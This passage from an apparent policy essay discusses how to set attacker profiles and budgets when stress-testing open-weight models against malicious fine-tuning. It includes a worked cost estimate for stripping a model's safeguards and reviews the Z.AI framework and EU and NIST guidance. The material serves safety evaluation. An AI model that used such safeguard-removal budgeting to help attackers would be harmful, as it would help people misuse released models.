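| Money | Under $1,000 | $1,000–$50,000 | $50,000–$1 million | $1–10 million | Over $10 million |
| Time | Under a day | A day to a week | A week to a month | 1–6 months | Over 6 months |

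A profile gives a tier, or a range of tiers, for each attribute. One of Zhang's two examples is a radicalised microbiologist with graduate training, who works alone for several months with under $1,000 and access to a university laboratory. The other is a criminal group of five hackers with more money and technical skill but less knowledge of their targets, who want results within a week. The microbiologist mainly needs a model's help with planning, while the hackers need information about their targets, even though someone might call both "moderately capable".

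Zhang based the money tiers on what past attackers spent. In a study of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all cost less than $50,000. The September 11 attacks cost about $900,000 in 2026 dollars, and the sarin programme of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo cost about $69 million. Zhang places large-scale malicious fine-tuning, the kind OpenAI simulated, in the $1–10 million tier, far above the cost of nearly all the European plots. But the past attacks were planned without AI, so we can't infer from their costs how much people would spend if a model made a more destructive attack feasible.

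The profiles also leave out how many such attackers exist and how likely they are to act. A developer needs both to turn a test result into an estimate of risk.

Zhang also compared the safety policies of the twelve frontier developers that had published one by April 2026. The start-up Magic was unusually specific, describing one possible attacker as a talented computer-science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Google DeepMind refers to "low to medium resourced actors" and Meta to "a group with extensive resources", and Zhang found that the policies often left such labels undefined. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no attacker in either field. Most of the twelve make closed models, while major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have published little about the attackers they assume.

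Test designers have to guess what vague labels mean. For example, Zhang asks whether an attacker's time and money correspond better to five attempts at a problem or a hundred. The answer can greatly change the result, as OpenAI's estimate of 367 attempts per hacking challenge suggests.

Zhang compares a written profile to the analysis plans that medical researchers file before a trial. A developer that has committed to a profile can't quietly assume a weaker attacker after seeing a bad result. Zhang also suggests that an outside body check whether the tests match the profile and record both in a public registry.

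### Turning a profile into a test budget

Zhang doesn't convert either example into a fine-tuning budget, but the tiers allow a rough calculation for the criminal group. The group is in tier 3 for technical skill, which means it can build software around a model but can't change the weights. Suppose that one member can also fine-tune, which raises the group to tier 4, and that the target model has about 70 billion parameters.

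O'Brien and colleagues' 10,000-step attack took 34 GPU-hours on a model one tenth that size, so one trial here would take about 340 GPU-hours. At $3 per GPU-hour, that would cost roughly $1,000.

| Part of the budget | Setting | Tier it follows from |
|---|---|---|
| Method | LoRA and full fine-tuning, with simple agent software | Technical skill, 4 |
| Data | Public datasets and other models' outputs, nothing that only an expert could write | Knowledge, 2 |
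| Compute | $40,000 out of a total of $50,000 | Money, bottom of 3 |
| Search | About 40 trials | Follows from the compute |
| Time | Five days of computing within a one-week operation | Time, 2 |

The remaining $10,000 has to cover data and running the finished model. Running costs may matter a lot for hacking. Zhang cites work by the UK AI Security Institute in which models succeeded more often at hacking tasks when testers let them generate more text.

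Forty trials would have an 87% chance of finding an attack that works for one configuration in 20. But fitting them into five days would take about 110 GPUs running at once. If the group had only eight GPUs and couldn't rent more, it could finish just two trials, and its chance would fall to about 10%. With 25 days of computing on the same eight GPUs, it could finish 14 trials and have about an even chance. A tester who matched only the group's budget would therefore overestimate what it could do.

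Tier 3 also covers a wide range of budgets. At the top of the tier, the same share of the budget would pay for nearly 800 trials, although running them in five days would take more than 2,000 GPUs. Testers who want a result that holds for the whole tier should assume a budget at its upper end.

Assigning attackers to tiers is less objective than the table suggests. Tier 2 for technical skill requires running a copy of the model, but Zhang puts the microbiologist there despite describing someone with little experience beyond basic consumer interfaces. The criminal group rents its infrastructure but is in the tier for attackers who own and control theirs. If Zhang's own examples are this hard to classify, different developers will probably classify the same attacker differently. Developers could reduce this problem by having several people assign tiers independently and testing against the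 highest tier assigned.

### A framework that makes fine-tuning tests a condition of release

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, November 2026) gives a fuller account of the attackers an open-weight developer has in mind. The developer, Z.AI, is the Chinese company behind the GLM models, and it developed the approach with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. Tse, Galeev and colleagues say developers should treat worst-case capability tests under adversarial fine-tuning as "a necessary step" for open-weight release.

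The framework sets the acceptable level of risk by considering four dimensions together:

- **Deployment environment** is where and how people use the model, including any rules and oversight.
- **Threat source** is who or what could cause harm, such as criminals, operator error or the model's own faults.
- **Enabling capability** is what the model can do that makes a particular harm possible.
- **Societal resilience** is how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm.

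A release crosses the threshold when the first three together exceed what society's resilience can absorb. Tse and colleagues call this a holistic judgement and offer no formula for it. They add that the same model could be acceptable in one society and unacceptable in another. Since people anywhere can download open weights, a developer would presumably have to consider the least resilient society the model could affect.

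Tse and colleagues base their case for a wider safety margin on the first three dimensions. A company that runs a closed model can monitor users, filter requests and close accounts, which reduces the harm a given capability causes. Releasing the weights removes those controls and lets many more people modify the model. They conclude that developers should treat an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of measured capability than a closed one. They accept that the contrast isn't absolute, because customers can use paid fine-tuning services to override a closed model's safeguards.

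How much lower the limit should be depends on which version the developer tested. Suppose a closed model becomes too dangerous at a score of 70, and fine-tuning can add 10 points. A developer who tests the open model as released should set the limit at 60 or below. A developer who tests a fine-tuned version shouldn't subtract the 10 points, because the score already includes them. That developer still needs some margin for better attacks than the ones tested and for the lack of monitoring after release.

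The framework sorts releases into three zones. In the green zone, the developer can publish the weights if the risk is acceptable even for uncensored or maliciously fine-tuned versions. In the yellow zone, the developer limits access or releases the model in stages, and in the red zone it suspends the release. Z.AI released its own GLM-5.3 in stages. In August 2026, citing dual-use risks, the company gave the model first to vetted security partners, then opened access more widely, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

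Tse and colleagues don't say how many training steps, trials or dollars the fine-tuning test should involve, so a developer could run one short LoRA attack and claim to have taken the necessary step. They also write that tampering tests give "tighter upper bounds" on what an outsider could extract, which is too optimistic because such tests give only lower bounds.

One recommendation is to use the most intensive testing for open models that exceed the best closed ones, and lighter checks for those well below. This saves effort on releases that add little to what is already available. But as closed models improve, an open model could qualify for lighter checks even if it is as dangerous as one that needed an outside audit a year earlier.

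### What European and American guidance asks of testers

Companies can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission, the code's safety and security section applies only to the few providers of the most advanced models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk. The experts who led the drafting assumed there would be about 5 to 15 such providers. Companies may also comply in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, and the Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin in August 2026.

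The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, published in July 2025, requires signatory companies to use elicitation methods that at least match those of the misuse actors in the risk scenario being studied. Companies must also test whether their safeguards withstand pressure such as fine-tuning attacks, to the extent that their case for the model depends on those safeguards. The safeguards must be robust enough for how the company plans to release the model.

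Besides matching the attacker, the company must add a safety margin to account for the possibility that its tests may have failed to draw out the model's full capability and that someone may disable its safeguards. It must provide enough staff, engineering support and computing power for long runs and repeat runs. The chapter suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

A test of 20 business days lasts less than a month, so it matches the time available to a tier 3 attacker in Zhang's tiers. The microbiologist in Zhang's example is in tier 4. A large team can make up for some of the missing time by running trials in parallel, but unlike an attacker with six months, it can't wait for new tools to appear.

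The matching rule is only as strict as the scenarios, which each company writes for itself. A company whose scenarios include only novice attackers has to match only that level of skill. Elsewhere, the chapter requires companies to specify which attackers their security should keep from stealing the weights, but that duty ends once the weights are public. A similar duty to publish a profile of the attacker assumed in each model evaluation would make the matching rule easier to check.

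*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) is a draft of voluntary guidelines from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It recommends that developers identify likely attackers before training a model, along with the chain of tasks each would have to complete to cause harm. It also recommends estimating the number of potential attackers and their motives, which Zhang's profiles leave out.

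Developers should test the model at the best performance they can get from it, including by fine-tuning it. The U.S. AI Safety Institute recognises that developers may not have an attacker's time, expertise or equipment, and that imitating some attacks realistically may be unethical or too dangerous. It recommends that they account for any such gap when interpreting the results. When testing safeguards, developers can also compensate for the gap by making the testers' job easier, for instance by giving them more access to the model or dividing a complex task into parts.

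Neither document explains how to measure the gap. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, responded to an earlier draft of the American guidelines in *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024). It warned that threat modelling was too immature for developers to be sure of applying such recommendations effectively. Zhang's tiers would at least show where a gap lies, but not how much a one-tier difference in skill or time changes the result.

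### A modest attacker or the strongest one

The main reason to assume a modest attacker is that few people can modify the largest models. Tse and colleagues point out that running and fine-tuning these models takes substantial computing power and expertise, which concentrates the risk among well-resourced groups. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes, so just holding them in memory takes twenty 80-gigabyte GPUs, and training needs more. But renting a hundred GPUs at $3 an hour each would cost only $300 an hour, so the shortage of people who can run such a job is probably a bigger obstacle than its price.

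A release can also look more dangerous than it is if evaluators assume a very strong attacker. Zhang's highest budget tier covers budgets large enough to train a frontier model from scratch. An attacker who can do that has less need for someone else's weights, so the release may add little to what they can already do. Blocking the release would still deprive researchers, small companies and people defending computer networks of a useful model.

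Testing with strong tampering attacks also takes a lot of computing. Casper and colleagues note that this is a particular difficulty for anyone trying to evaluate thousands of models, as platforms that host them might want to. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) calls on researchers to document how effective and how burdensome each evaluation is, so that regulators can accept a less burdensome test if it is equally effective. TamperBench's results showed that a set of attacks that takes less computing isn't always as effective.

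The argument for assuming the strongest attacker is that only one person has to succeed. Someone with the skill to remove a model's safeguards can publish the modified copy, and people who could not have made it themselves can download it. Tse and colleagues distinguish four types of user, from ordinary people who rely on ready-made tools to groups with resources comparable to a developer's. They argue that the interaction between these types matters more than any single type.

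Suppose 200 teams could strip a model's safeguards, and each has a 2% chance of doing so and publishing the result. If they act independently, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%. If only 20 teams have the skill, the chance is 33%. A model that is hard to modify is therefore somewhat safer, but the protection weakens as more people learn how to modify it. Attackers as a whole also have much longer than the week given to the criminal group in Zhang's example, because the weights remain public for years and each new group can build on what earlier ones published.

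Redistribution has limits. Many people share uncensored models openly, but a criminal group or a government that has trained a model for a particular attack may prefer to keep it secret. A modified copy is as large as the original, so people without the hardware to run it would need someone to host it. The copy also doesn't provide a laboratory, materials or practical experience. If Zhang's microbiologist downloaded a version someone else had fine-tuned, the lack of fine-tuning skill would no longer matter, but the $1,000 limit and the shared laboratory still would.

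Both arguments can be right if the person who modifies the model and the person who uses it are different people. Testers could set the fine-tuning budget to match that of the strongest group likely to publish a modified copy. They could then give the resulting model to people who match weaker attacker profiles and measure how much harm it would help them do. If the group modifying the model would probably keep it secret, testers should instead give it to people with that group's skills and equipment.

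Testers can also save money by starting with a modest attack. If it already makes the model too dangerous, they can skip the more expensive tests, because a stronger attacker could do at least as much. A model that passes still needs those tests. The UK's AI Security Institute uses elicitation experiments partly to model threat actors. Running the same experiment at several levels of attacker skill and spending would show how quickly the danger rises.

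### Whether a test can show that a model is safe

In February 2026, David Krueger, a professor of machine learning at the research institute Mila, told a Canadian House of Commons committee that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". According to Zhang, who quotes the testimony, Krueger doesn't expect any amount of investment to solve this in the foreseeable future.

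The objection is consistent with the mathematics of worst-case testing, and developers have met similar limits in practice. Zhang reports that Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 extensively but could not confidently rule out that the model might help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction.

A failed attack can still be evidence of safety, especially if the testers were stronger than the assumed attacker. The American advice to compensate for weaker testers suggests how to do this. A developer could give the test team more money, better data and fuller access than the assumed attacker would have, and set tasks no harder than the real ones. If this team can't make the model dangerous, the assumed attacker probably can't either.

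A failed attack in testing is more reassuring if the test was likely to find a real danger. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that the assumed attacker could make the model dangerous. If the test would detect that danger 80% of the time and never gives a false alarm, a clean result lowers the chance to about 8%. If it would detect the danger only 30% of the time, the chance falls only to about 23%.

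Nobody knows the true detection rate for a new model, although trying the same attack on password-locked models can give a rough idea. Krueger's objection is right if showing that a model is safe means proving it, but it would go too far if it meant that a clean result should never change anyone's estimate.

The reply also requires the test team to be at least as strong as the assumed attacker in every respect. Zhang's tiers make this easy to check. A company with tier 5 technical skill, $10 million and a month for testing has more skill, money and time than the criminal group. But it has less time than the microbiologist, so its clean result is weaker evidence about someone who can keep trying for half a year.

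Such evidence also weakens as real attackers improve. Tse and colleagues recommend retesting whenever the developer materially changes a model's training, tools or form of release. For open weights, new attack methods and cheaper computing should also prompt retesting.
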